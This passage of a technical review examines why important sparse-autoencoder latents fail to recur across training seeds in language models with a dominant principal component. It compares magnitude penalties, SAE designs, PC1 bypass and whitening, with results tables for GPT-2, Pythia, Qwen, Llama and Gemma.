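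However, real tiles are not freely interchangeable. Delisle and Tan reinitialised only the aligned group and retrained it for 5,000 steps, 40 times across eight models. The reconstruction error never came within 1% of what the original group reached with the same extra training. The rest of the dictionary has probably adapted to the tiles it was trained with, and the proof doesn't account for this because it covers only an isolated signal.

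### Adding a magnitude penalty

To test the role of activation size, Delisle and Tan added a penalty β Σ zⱼ to the TopK loss and trained five GPT-2 SAEs at each of four strengths:

| β | Shared, top 50 | Shared, all latents | L0 | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 45.8% | 64.0 | 0.1394 |
| 0.03 | 14.8% | 47.9% | 64.0 | 0.1389 |
| 0.1 | 52.1% | 51.2% | 63.8 | 0.1387 |
| 0.3 | 94.9% | 57.3% | 63.5 | 0.1387 |

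The strongest penalty made nearly all of the top 50 reproducible, and neither L0 nor the error outside PC1 changed by more than 1%. In Pythia-1.4B, sharing rose from 10% to 94% at β = 0.1, again with almost no downside. With a much stronger penalty of β = 10, however, only about eight latents per token remained active in that model, and the content FVU more than doubled.

A single aligned latent did not replace the tiles, although the proof suggests that one would. The number of GPT-2 latents with an alignment between 0.01 and 0.3 rose from 65 to about 1,300, and these latents still made up 73% of the top 50. However, 72% of them now recurred, compared with 3% before. Outside PC1, the average cosine between matched top latents also rose, from 0.17 to 0.83.

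Delisle and Tan don't explain the increase, but their centring may cause it. In the running example, subtracting the arithmetic mean leaves every ordinary token at −30 along v. The sum of activations is smallest when latents point along the whole activation, so the penalty would favour content latents that tilt towards −v. A latent pointing along an ordinary token's whole activation would have an alignment of 900/4,500, or 0.2, which is within the observed range. If centring is the cause, most of the new latents should point away from the spikes along PC1.

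The penalty can also leave almost no latents active, as it did with β = 0.3 in a separate GPT-2 experiment that limited the size of the gradients. The SAE still reconstructed most of PC1, so its total FVU was only 0.046, but outside PC1 it did no better than always outputting the mean.

### Comparing SAE designs

The other SAE designs give broadly the same answer. These are the shares of the top 50 latents that recur:

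| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6% | 33% | 32% | 47% | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 17.5% | 11.5% | 11% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 62% | 61% | 99% | 97% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10% | 14% | 12% | 86% | 98.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 10% | 18% | 26% | 15% | 97% |
| Pythia-160M | 9% | 9.5% | 14.5% | 87% | 96.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 80.5% | 72.5% | 76% | 79% | 97% |
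| Gemma-2-9B | 90% | 90% | 75% | 63% | 95% |

Some TopK figures differ from those in the earlier table because Delisle and Tan ranked only 1,500 latents here and used different text. These changes raised the rate for Llama-3.1-8B from 39.5% to 56%, so differences of ten or fifteen points between designs may not be meaningful.

TopK, BatchTopK and this version of JumpReLU, which sets its thresholds from the data on a schedule, all show the reversal in the six models with the most dominant PC1. None of the three penalises activation size. ReLU with an L1 penalty doesn't show the reversal in any model.

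Gated SAEs determine whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires. Their sparsity penalty acts on whether it fires, and some of the parameters that set the strength receive no gradient from that penalty. On GPT-2, adding an L1 penalty on the activations at β = 0.1 raised sharing from 11% to 92%. Sharing reached 89% when the added penalty updated only the strength parameters, but stayed at 10% when it updated only the encoder weights used for both firing and strength. The increase in sharing is therefore closely tied to activation size.

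But the unmodified Gated results are erratic. On Pythia-6.9B, increasing the gate penalty's coefficient from 7 to 8 raised sharing from 15% to 77%, and one of the Qwen runs failed to train properly.

Switching entirely to ReLU with L1 makes reconstruction worse. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), ReLU with L1 explained 83.3% of the variance on layer 7 of GPT-2 with 62 active latents, whereas TopK explained 89.2% with 64. A likely reason is that the L1 penalty shrinks activations, an effect that *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) also describes. Adding a small penalty to TopK seems to avoid most of this drop in explained variance.

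### Starting with an aligned latent

Delisle and Tan also kept the plain TopK loss and changed only the initialisation. In ten GPT-2 runs, they started one latent's decoder direction along PC1 and let it train freely. The median number of tiles fell from 65 to 1, and top-50 sharing rose from 5.5% to 68%. TopK training can therefore keep a latent aligned with PC1 if it starts with one.

Random initialisation rarely provides such a latent. Among 3,072 random directions in 768 dimensions, the 64 closest to v typically have components of only 0.07 or slightly more along it. A spike activates these 64 first, so they receive the gradient. With another seed, a different 64 would. Delisle and Tan don't describe the process this way, but their tile counts are consistent with it. Halving or doubling the number of latents left the count at about 65, while halving k to 32 reduced it to 35. Doubling k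 to 128 raised it only to about 70, so something else limits the count there.

The aligned start made reconstruction worse, raising the median content FVU from 0.149 to 0.165. The number of latents firing regularly also fell, from about 2,860 to 2,110. The two solutions are equally good for an isolated signal, but evidently not for a whole dictionary trained this way. This makes initialisation a less attractive remedy than a small magnitude penalty or removing PC1 from the SAE's input.

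### Instability in the rest of the dictionary

Tiles explain only a small part of the differences between seeds. They make up about 1% of latents, while a third to a half of all latents in Delisle and Tan's SAEs fail to recur across seeds. Training without PC1 changes that rate only modestly in most models.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, had already found low rates of shared latents where massive activations are an unlikely cause. They trained TopK SAEs on the outputs of feed-forward blocks, most of which add little to the massive activations. They paired latents one to one with the Hungarian algorithm, and counted a pair as shared only if the encoder and decoder both gave that pairing with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this stricter test, two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents,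 and SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

With nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of latents still occurred in only one SAE, and many of those had good explanations. SAEs shared a smaller fraction of their latents when they had more latents or a higher k, and a larger fraction when they were trained longer. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were again more stable than TopK SAEs.

Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind that every Gemma Scope SAE started from the same random seed. Similarities between Gemma Scope SAEs for different layers, including the overlap between their dense subspaces, may therefore come partly from initialisation.

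Results from Gerasimov and colleagues seem to contradict the finding that important latents are unstable. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and a k of 64, using a billion tokens of web text. About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, while 10% recurred in at most 5%. They then removed random sets of stable or unstable latents, taking four times as many unstable ones to make up for their lower firing rates. Removing the unstable latents still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing the stable ones.

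The two results are compatible, because random sets measure the average latent and Delisle and Tan also find a weak positive correlation over the whole dictionary. PC1 also seems to have mattered less in the larger study, whose SAEs had an FVU of about 0.11. If PC1 held 97% of the variance and the SAEs reconstructed it well, their content FVU would be about 3.5, far worse than always outputting the mean. So either PC1 held less of the variance in those activations or the SAEs reconstructed it less accurately. Gerasimov and colleagues standardised the activations before training, which would have shrunk the spikes' coordinates the most if they used a separate standard deviation for each coordinate.

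Their explanation for ordinary instability resembles the one for tiles. Individual unstable latents don't recur across runs, but the subspaces they span largely do, which suggests that each run learns different directions within the same subspace. To check that this can happen, they built synthetic data from 80 generic features and 20 features confined to a shared plane. SAEs recovered the generic features in nearly every run, while latents for the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Tiles are even less constrained, because their components outside PC1 can point almost anywhere as long as they cancel out.

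Stability is also a useful check on interpretability scores. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents recurred from one SAE to another, but an automatic test could still give high scores to explanations of the latents.

A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss. A single average would miss the tiles, so reports should also include a rate for the top-ranked latents. Lim and Dasari (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, predict a TopK latent's stability from six statistics of a single run, which avoids training several SAEs. They find that latents in crowded parts of the dictionary are more likely to recur than isolated ones. For tiles, alignment with PC1 is a simpler warning sign that also requires only one run.

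### How much depends on the ablation

A latent's measured importance depends heavily on how its activations are replaced. Besides setting them to zero, Delisle and Tan tried replacing them with random draws from the same latent's values. When they did this at every token and included zeros in the draws, only 4% of GPT-2's top 50 latents under zeroing remained in the top 50. When they replaced only nonzero activations, using other nonzero values of the same latent, 83% did.

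The likely reason is that GPT-2's spikes hardly vary, so a tile fires at nearly the same strength each time and swapping its values changes little. Zeroing tests whether the model depends on the tile's contribution at all, while the restricted replacement tests whether variation in that contribution matters. The restricted replacement is usually the better test for finding latents that carry information about the text. It doesn't remove the problem in every model, since only 27.5% of the top 50 recurred in Pythia-1.4B and 52% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

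The Gemma models' lack of a reversal also depends on the measure. When Delisle and Tan ranked latents by activation times gradient, a common approximation to ablation, only 16% of the top 50 recurred in Gemma-2-9B and 45.5% in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 58% of all latents in each model. The Gemma models therefore seem to be affected, but to a lesser degree.

The training setup in this November 2026 preprint is also narrow for such a broad claim. The main experiments use Wikipedia paragraphs of at most 128 tokens and SAEs with only four latents per coordinate. Doubling the width didn't change the number of tiles in GPT-2, but nobody has looked for tiles across seeds in SAEs as large as the released ones.

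Short texts may exaggerate the effect in GPT-2. When Delisle and Tan left the first position out of the loss used for the ranking, top-50 sharing rose from 5.5% to 70% with the same SAEs. Removing a tile therefore seems to mostly harm the prediction made at the first token, where the model has no earlier context. In paragraphs of about 77 tokens, removing one of the top 50 raises the loss by an average of 0.097 nats per prediction. If the whole increase came from the first prediction, the average over 1,024 tokens would be about 0.007 nats. This is less than the 0.013 nats for the most important latents with little alignment, so tiles might no longer rank highest.

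## Removing the dominant direction or equalising the variance

Subtracting the mean or dividing by one constant leaves the covariance spectrum as uneven as before. Researchers can change its shape in two ways. PC1 bypass removes the dominant direction from the SAE's input and adds it back to the output. Whitening keeps every direction but rescales them to have about the same variance.

### How PC1 bypass works

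Delisle and Tan change ordinary SAE training as follows:

1. Compute the mean μ of the training activations and subtract it from each activation.
2. Estimate v₁, the unit vector along PC1, from the covariance of a sample. They used 50,000 activations.
3. Compute each token's PC1 coefficient c = v₁ · (x − μ), and subtract c v₁ from the centred activation.
4. Train the SAE to reconstruct what is left.
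5. When the SAE runs, add back the mean and the token's own PC1 component:

x̂ = μ + b + W_dec z + c v₁

The coefficient c comes directly from the input, so the output reproduces PC1 almost exactly and the studied model keeps its attention sinks. The bypass adds this one number per token, so a bypass SAE with a k of 64 uses up to 65 coefficients.

In the running example, a centred spike is 2,970v. Bypass removes all of it, so the SAE receives a zero vector. Bypass also removes the −30 along v that centring gave every ordinary token. But the estimate of v₁ has to be accurate. If it is off by one degree, a remnant of the spike with length 52 stays in the SAE's input, which is nearly the length of an ordinary token.

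### What bypass improves

The table shows how many of the 50 most important latents recur in another training run, and how much bypass lowers the content FVU and the splice cost. The exclusion column is for a simpler remedy, which leaves the SAE unchanged and drops PC1-aligned latents from the ranking.

| Model | Top 50 shared, standard | Bypass | Exclusion | Reduction in content FVU | Reduction in splice cost |
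|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6% | 99.5% | 95% | 33.9% | 43.8% |
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 73% | 77.5% | 2.2% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% | 94.5% | 90.5% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6% | 92% | 90% | 1.6% | 10.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4% | 95.5% | 96% | 1.9% | 10.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 13% | 83% | 87% | 1.4% | 7.8% |
| Pythia-70M | 47.5% | 81% | 81.5% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87% | 93.5% | 96% | 1.2% | 4.7% |
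| Gemma-2-9B | 92% | 94.5% | 92% | 0.8% | 2.8% |

In the models where important latents had recurred less often than others, sharing among important latents rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. This would be expected if tiles caused the problem, since an SAE whose input lacks PC1 doesn't need to build it out of tiles. Sharing across the whole dictionary barely changed in most models and stayed between 44% and 68%. In a GPT-2 test, adding the small magnitude penalty (β = 0.3) to bypass raised sharing from 66% to 95% with the same content FVU.

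The gains in reconstruction are small in every model except Qwen, and they don't come mainly from the extra coefficient. When Delisle and Tan cut k to 63, so that both SAEs used 64 numbers per token, bypass kept 68–80% of its gain in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B, and 99% in Qwen.

Part of the gain comes because latents are no longer needed to represent spikes. In GPT-2, the bypass cut the error outside PC1 on large-norm tokens from 247 to 106. On ordinary tokens, the error fell only from 576 to 565, but these tokens are so common that they account for 84% of the total improvement.

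Even on ordinary tokens, Qwen's standard SAEs use about 27 active latents for PC1-aligned directions, compared with three in GPT-2, probably because the spikes displace Qwen's mean. Bypass removes both the spikes and this displacement. Computing the mean from ordinary tokens might therefore achieve some of the same improvement, but probably not most of it, because two thirds of Qwen's gain comes from the large-norm tokens.

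The reductions in splice cost in the table come from one seed per model, so they are less certain than they appear. In a separate comparison with three seeds, bypass lowered Qwen's spliced loss from 2.505 to 2.462 nats but left GPT-2's unchanged at 4.114.

Bypass also helps little where PC1 isn't dominant. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, top-50 sharing fell from 96% to 92%. On the vision model DINOv2-base, bypass lowered the content FVU by 3%, but sharing across the whole dictionary fell from 29% to 17%. Removing a random direction instead left sharing at 29%, so many of this model's recurring latents were apparently tied to PC1.

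### Where bypass helps less

More reproducible latents are not necessarily easier to interpret, so Delisle and Tan tested interpretability too. One language model described each of the 100 most important latents in a sentence, and a second model used the description to predict where the latent fires. In GPT-2, the AUC of these predictions rose from 0.47 to 0.73 when Qwen2.5-32B wrote the descriptions and Mistral Small made the predictions, and from 0.67 to 0.72 when they swapped roles. The AUC also rose in Qwen-2.5-7B and the three Pythia models tested.

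On Llama-3.1-8B, however, it fell from about 0.83 to 0.74, whichever model did the writing. It fell by 0.04 on Gemma-2-2B, which is close to the margin of error. Llama's tiles may have scored well because they fire almost only on the BOS token, a pattern easy to describe and predict. Randomly chosen Llama latents scored about the same with and without bypass, so the drop probably comes from a change in which latents rank highest. Even with bypass, the most important latents were usually harder to describe than random ones.

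Bypass changed average probing accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers for sentiment, news topic and emotion on 20 latents from each SAE, chosen by how informative they were about each label. This method would rarely select tiles.

Steering gave a clearer but uneven benefit. The task was to make a model switch between "is" and "are". Delisle and Tan took a sentence, changed its subject from singular to plural or the reverse, and copied the values of five latents from the changed sentence into the original one. An edit succeeded if it flipped the verb, and if the same edit left the verb alone when only a distracting noun had changed. They chose the five latents from the top 50:

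| Model | Standard ranking | PC1-aligned latents excluded | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.1% |

When tiles fill the top 50, the list evidently contains no latents related to grammatical number. Doubling the strength of the edits raised success with bypass to 49% in GPT-2 and 72% in Pythia-1.4B, while the standard rankings stayed at zero in both. A single latent did nearly as well as five, so success may depend on whether one suitable latent appears in the list. On a harder task, identifying the indirect object of a sentence, GPT-2 improved from 0.4% to about 10%, but no other model exceeded 4% with any ranking.

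### Dropping aligned latents from the ranking

Bypass requires training a new SAE. For an existing SAE, Delisle and Tan instead exclude all latents with an alignment of at least 0.01 from the ranking. This leaves the dictionary and reconstruction unchanged, and it made the top 50 latents about as reproducible as bypass did. In GPT-2, removing one of the selected latents raised the loss by 0.013 nats on average, compared with 0.014 nats with bypass.

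The cutoff excludes 0.7–3.9% of the live latents, but not all of them are tiles. In 512 dimensions, about 2.4% of random directions have an alignment above 0.01, while in 4,096 dimensions almost none do. Pythia-70M has 512 dimensions and loses the largest share of its latents, so many of those excluded may be ordinary. The cutoff also works poorly for SAEs trained with a magnitude penalty. At β = 0.3, it would exclude about 1,300 of GPT-2's 3,072 latents, most of which are reproducible.

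Exclusion is the better first choice for someone who only wants a list of important latents, because it requires no retraining and works about as well as bypass. Bypass is worth the retraining when the reconstruction also matters, as in Qwen.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is an SAE that takes two activations as input, for example from two layers or two versions of a model, and reconstructs both from one set of latents. Researchers use crosscoders to find what two models share and where they differ, so a latent that depends on the random seed could be mistaken for a real difference between the models.

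Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders on four pairs of activations from Pythia-1.4B: two identical copies, two copies with the first principal component (PC1) doubled in one, two different layers, and two stages of pretraining. They ranked latents by how much the squared error rose when they removed each one. Only 3–4% of the top 50 latents recurred across seeds, but 83–93% did when they bypassed PC1 in both inputs. The share stayed below 4% when they instead bypassed a random direction or gave each output its own scale.

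The content FVU fell by 21–31%, compared with 1.6% for ordinary SAEs on the same model. Delisle and Tan don't explain the difference. The jump in sharing is less surprising, because a ranking by squared error favours any latent that helps reconstruct a spike.

### What the SAE no longer describes

Adding PC1 back means the studied model still receives it, but no latent explains the coefficient c. If PC1 carries information, a researcher who looks only at the latents will miss it. Delisle and Tan measured how well a linear regression could predict a token's position (on a log scale) from its activation. Removing PC1 reduced the share of variation explained from 99% to 83% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 68% in Gemma-2-9B, probably because PC1 distinguishes the first token from the others. Removing it did not affect how well the current token's frequency could be predicted.

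Projecting out PC1 also removes part of any feature that overlaps with it. If a feature's direction has a cosine of 0.3 with v₁, projection removes 9% of its squared length, and two features that differ mainly along v₁ become hard to tell apart. This matters most in layers where PC1 reflects ordinary variation between tokens instead of spikes. In those layers, the coefficient c should be studied as an additional latent.

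The removed component must also be restored at the layer where it was removed. Delisle and Tan removed PC1 from the output of an early feed-forward block in Llama-3.1-8B, which raised the loss from 2.60 to 10.91 nats. Restoring the original PC1 coefficient at layer 16 lowered the loss only to 10.82, presumably because the layers in between had already run without their attention sinks.

Removing more than one component seems to gain little. On Pythia-160M, top-50 sharing was 4% with nothing removed, 86% without PC1 and 90% without the top two components. With 5 to 50 components removed, it was between 74% and 84%. The comparison used only two seeds, so differences of a few points mean little. Each further component removed leaves the SAE less variance to model and adds a coefficient that no latent explains. With 50 components bypassed and a k of 64, nearly half of the coefficients used in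 each reconstruction would belong to those components rather than to latents.

### PCA whitening

Whitening avoids having to decide which directions count as content. Let U be the matrix whose columns are the principal components and Λ the diagonal matrix of their variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on. The whitened activation is

y = (Λ + εI)^(−1/2) Uᵀ (x − μ)

and the inverse is

x = μ + U (Λ + εI)^(1/2) y

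Uᵀ expresses the centred activation in terms of principal components, and the other factor divides each component by roughly its standard deviation. The regulariser ε, a small constant, prevents division by numbers close to zero. The inverse must use the same ε, or every recovered component will be slightly too small.

Suppose ε is zero, and let eᵢ be the SAE's error along component i in original units. The FVU of that component alone is FVUᵢ = E eᵢ² / λᵢ. The two squared errors are then

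E‖x − x̂‖² = Σ λᵢ FVUᵢ

E‖y − ŷ‖² = Σ FVUᵢ

Training an SAE on raw activations gives each principal component importance in proportion to its variance, while training on whitened activations gives all components equal importance. In the running example with 768 coordinates, whitening reduces PC1's share of the variance from 96% to 1/768, or 0.13%. It also shrinks the norm of a spike from 2,970 to about 10, below an ordinary token's whitened norm of about 28.

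Whitening magnifies directions that vary very little, which may hold a rare feature or only noise. A component with a variance of 0.01 counts as much as one with a variance of 1,000, so an SAE can use latents to reproduce noise. The regulariser ε limits this. A component with variance λ before whitening has variance λ/(λ + ε) afterwards, which is close to 1 when λ is far above ε, one half when they are equal, and about 0.01 when λ is a hundredth of ε. The choice of ε therefore sets the variance below which directions get little weight.

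The smallest variances are also the hardest to estimate. With 32,768 independent samples in 2,304 dimensions, random matrix theory predicts that even if all true variances were 1, the estimates would range from about 0.54 to 1.60. Whitening would magnify the directions with underestimated variances too much. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so the real errors are probably larger.

### Whitening on SAEBench

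Those are the dimensions of the sample that Sarawatula and Klindt (2026), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, used to fit the whitening for Gemma-2-2B. They also tested Pythia-160M, training ReLU and TopK SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents on 500 million tokens each. They scored the SAEs on SAEBench, a suite of tests for SAEs:

| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
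|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, best latent | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Cross-entropy score | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |

Spurious correlation removal tests whether deleting 20 latents can stop a classifier from relying on the wrong cue, such as gender when it should predict profession. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether deleting the latents for one class harms only that class. For ReLU SAEs, whitening raised the first score by 54% and the second by 372%, but both started very low, and the whitened ReLU SAEs still scored below TopK SAEs without whitening. For TopK SAEs, neither change was statistically significant.

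The rise in sparse probing, about 5.5 percentage points for both designs, is the more convincing result. It is also the one that holds for TopK SAEs, where the number of active latents is fixed. Sarawatula and Klindt instead paired the ReLU SAEs by penalty coefficient, and the same coefficient can produce a different L0 on whitened data.

They describe the reconstruction losses as modest, at 2–5%, but the losses are larger when measured as error. The FVU rose by 22% for ReLU and 26% for TopK, and the cross-entropy score's distance from a perfect 1 more than doubled for ReLU and tripled for TopK. Whether these losses are acceptable depends on whether someone wants to interpret the latents or splice the SAE into the model.

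It isn't clear whether these results come from a loss computed in original or whitened units. Sarawatula and Klindt write that they convert the reconstruction back to original units before computing the error. This would restore the original weights λᵢ, so whitening would change only the encoder's input and the scale of the sparsity penalty. But they also attribute the worse reconstruction to whitening giving all directions equal importance, which would require computing the loss in whitened units. The fall in explained variance is more consistent with a loss in whitened units, but doesn't prove that they used one.

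Their theoretical argument rests on a simulation with two sparse signals mixed in two dimensions. The directions that gave the sparsest code matched the true ones only after whitening. This is a standard result when there are as many independent signals as dimensions, because whitening makes the signals' directions perpendicular. An SAE has to find many more directions than there are dimensions, and they can't all be perpendicular, so the simulation gives only limited support for the same effect in language models.

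### Bypass and whitening compared

Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with each method, giving all of them 64 coefficients per token in total. The bypass SAEs had a k of 63. Each cell gives the content FVU, followed by the spliced loss in nats:

| Model | Standard | Bypass | Whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.137 / 4.114 | 0.134 / 4.116 | 0.134 / 4.136 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.221 / 3.196 | 0.219 / 3.184 | 0.218 / 3.202 |
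| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.323 / 2.505 | 0.202 / 2.465 | 0.196 / 2.465 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.198 / 3.042 | 0.195 / 3.036 | 0.200 / 3.041 |

In Qwen, bypass lowered the content error by 37.6% and whitening lowered it by 39.4%. Total FVU fell from 0.00040 to 0.00025 with bypass but rose 2.4-fold, to 0.00096, with whitening. About three quarters of the whitened SAE's squared error lies along PC1, where its training loss gives errors little weight. The spliced loss was the same for both methods, so an error of under 3% along PC1 seems harmless to this model. Ranking the methods by total FVU would therefore reflect a fourfold difference that has no effect on the model's predictions.

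Delisle and Tan tested only partial whitening, because they set the regulariser ε to 10⁻⁴ λ₁, where λ₁ is the variance along PC1. In Qwen, the directions outside PC1 together hold only about 0.12% of the variance, or twelve times ε. At most a dozen of them can therefore have a variance above ε, and the regulariser keeps the other 3,570 or so well short of equal variance. With this ε, whitening mostly shrinks PC1, which would explain why it performs much like bypass. A much smaller ε might reproduce the gains and losses that Sarawatula and Klindt found, but it would also amplify more noise.

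For a language model with massive activations, bypass is safer than whitening. It leaves the relative weights of all the other directions unchanged and needs only one direction and the mean. In all four models, its loss was lower than whitening's or within 0.001 nats of it. There is better evidence that whitening improves the latents on SAEBench, but these papers don't report the same tests for bypass.

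### Latents that stay dead after centring

Whitening is also useful in models where centring leaves many latents dead. Simon and colleagues found the worst case in Evo1, a genomic model in which 4 of the 4,096 principal components account for 99% of the variance. Centring lowered the share of latents that were dead at the start of training from 96% to 73%, but about 58% were still dead at the end.

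These latents are dead because TopK never selects them. A latent with encoder row w has pre-activation variance Σ λⱼ wⱼ², where wⱼ is the row's component along principal component j. Suppose a single component held all the variance. Every latent's pre-activation would then be its own wⱼ times the same number. TopK would always select the 64 latents with the largest wⱼ on tokens where that number is positive, and the 64 with the most negative wⱼ on the others. Only 128 of 8,192 latents could ever fire, so 98.4% would be dead. With four strong components, more latents can fire, but one with small weights on all four still tends to be outranked by another with larger weights in a similar pattern. In Evo1, the live latents had a median pre-activation variance 2.9 times that of the dead ones.

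GPT-2 doesn't have this problem, although its PC1 can hold 97% of the variance. There, the variance comes from about 1% of tokens, and on all the others the latents compete on nearly equal terms. Simon and colleagues therefore bring all tokens to the same norm before measuring how concentrated the variance is. Their measure is the effective rank,

exp( −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ ), with pᵢ = λᵢ / Σ λⱼ

which equals m when m components share the variance equally. It is about 3 in layer 14 of Evo1, or 0.07% of the model's coordinates, compared with 46% in the last layer of GPT-2.

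They advise whitening when the effective rank is below about 2% of the number of coordinates. This threshold gives false alarms. In three of the eight models whose worst layers fall below it, centring left at most 2.3% of latents dead, compared with 21–73% in the other five. Counting dead latents in a freshly initialised, centred SAE is nearly as quick as computing the effective rank, and it shows directly whether centring is enough.

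Whitening brought the initial death rate to zero in every model, because a random encoder row then captures the same variance whatever its direction. Partial whitening was enough in Evo1. When Simon and colleagues replaced each variance λ with λ^(1−α), the death rate reached zero at an α of about 0.6, which reduces a thousandfold difference in variance to a sixteenfold one. Rescaling each coordinate to unit variance lowered the death rate only from 73% to 49%, because it leaves the correlations between coordinates in place.

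All of these rates are for untrained SAEs. In Evo1, four directions account for 99% of the variance, and the revived latents would mostly represent the remaining 1%. The fact that latents are live is not evidence that this remainder contains anything meaningful.

Active Subspace Initialization, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2025, projects the initial encoder and decoder weights onto the leading principal components, so that every latent starts in directions with substantial variance. It doesn't change the data or the loss. According to Simon and colleagues, Wang and colleagues developed it for the outputs of attention blocks, which had an effective rank between 1,000 and 2,400, and used 768 components by default.

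That default is far too large for layers with an effective rank between 3 and 31, because one or two components still dominate the other 766. In Evo1, death rates were low only when the initialization used one or two components, which starts the whole dictionary on a line or in a plane. Active Subspace Initialization is therefore more promising for moderately concentrated activations than for a model like Evo1. Another option is to bypass Evo1's four dominant components, which would add four coefficients per token, but Simon and colleagues didn't try it.
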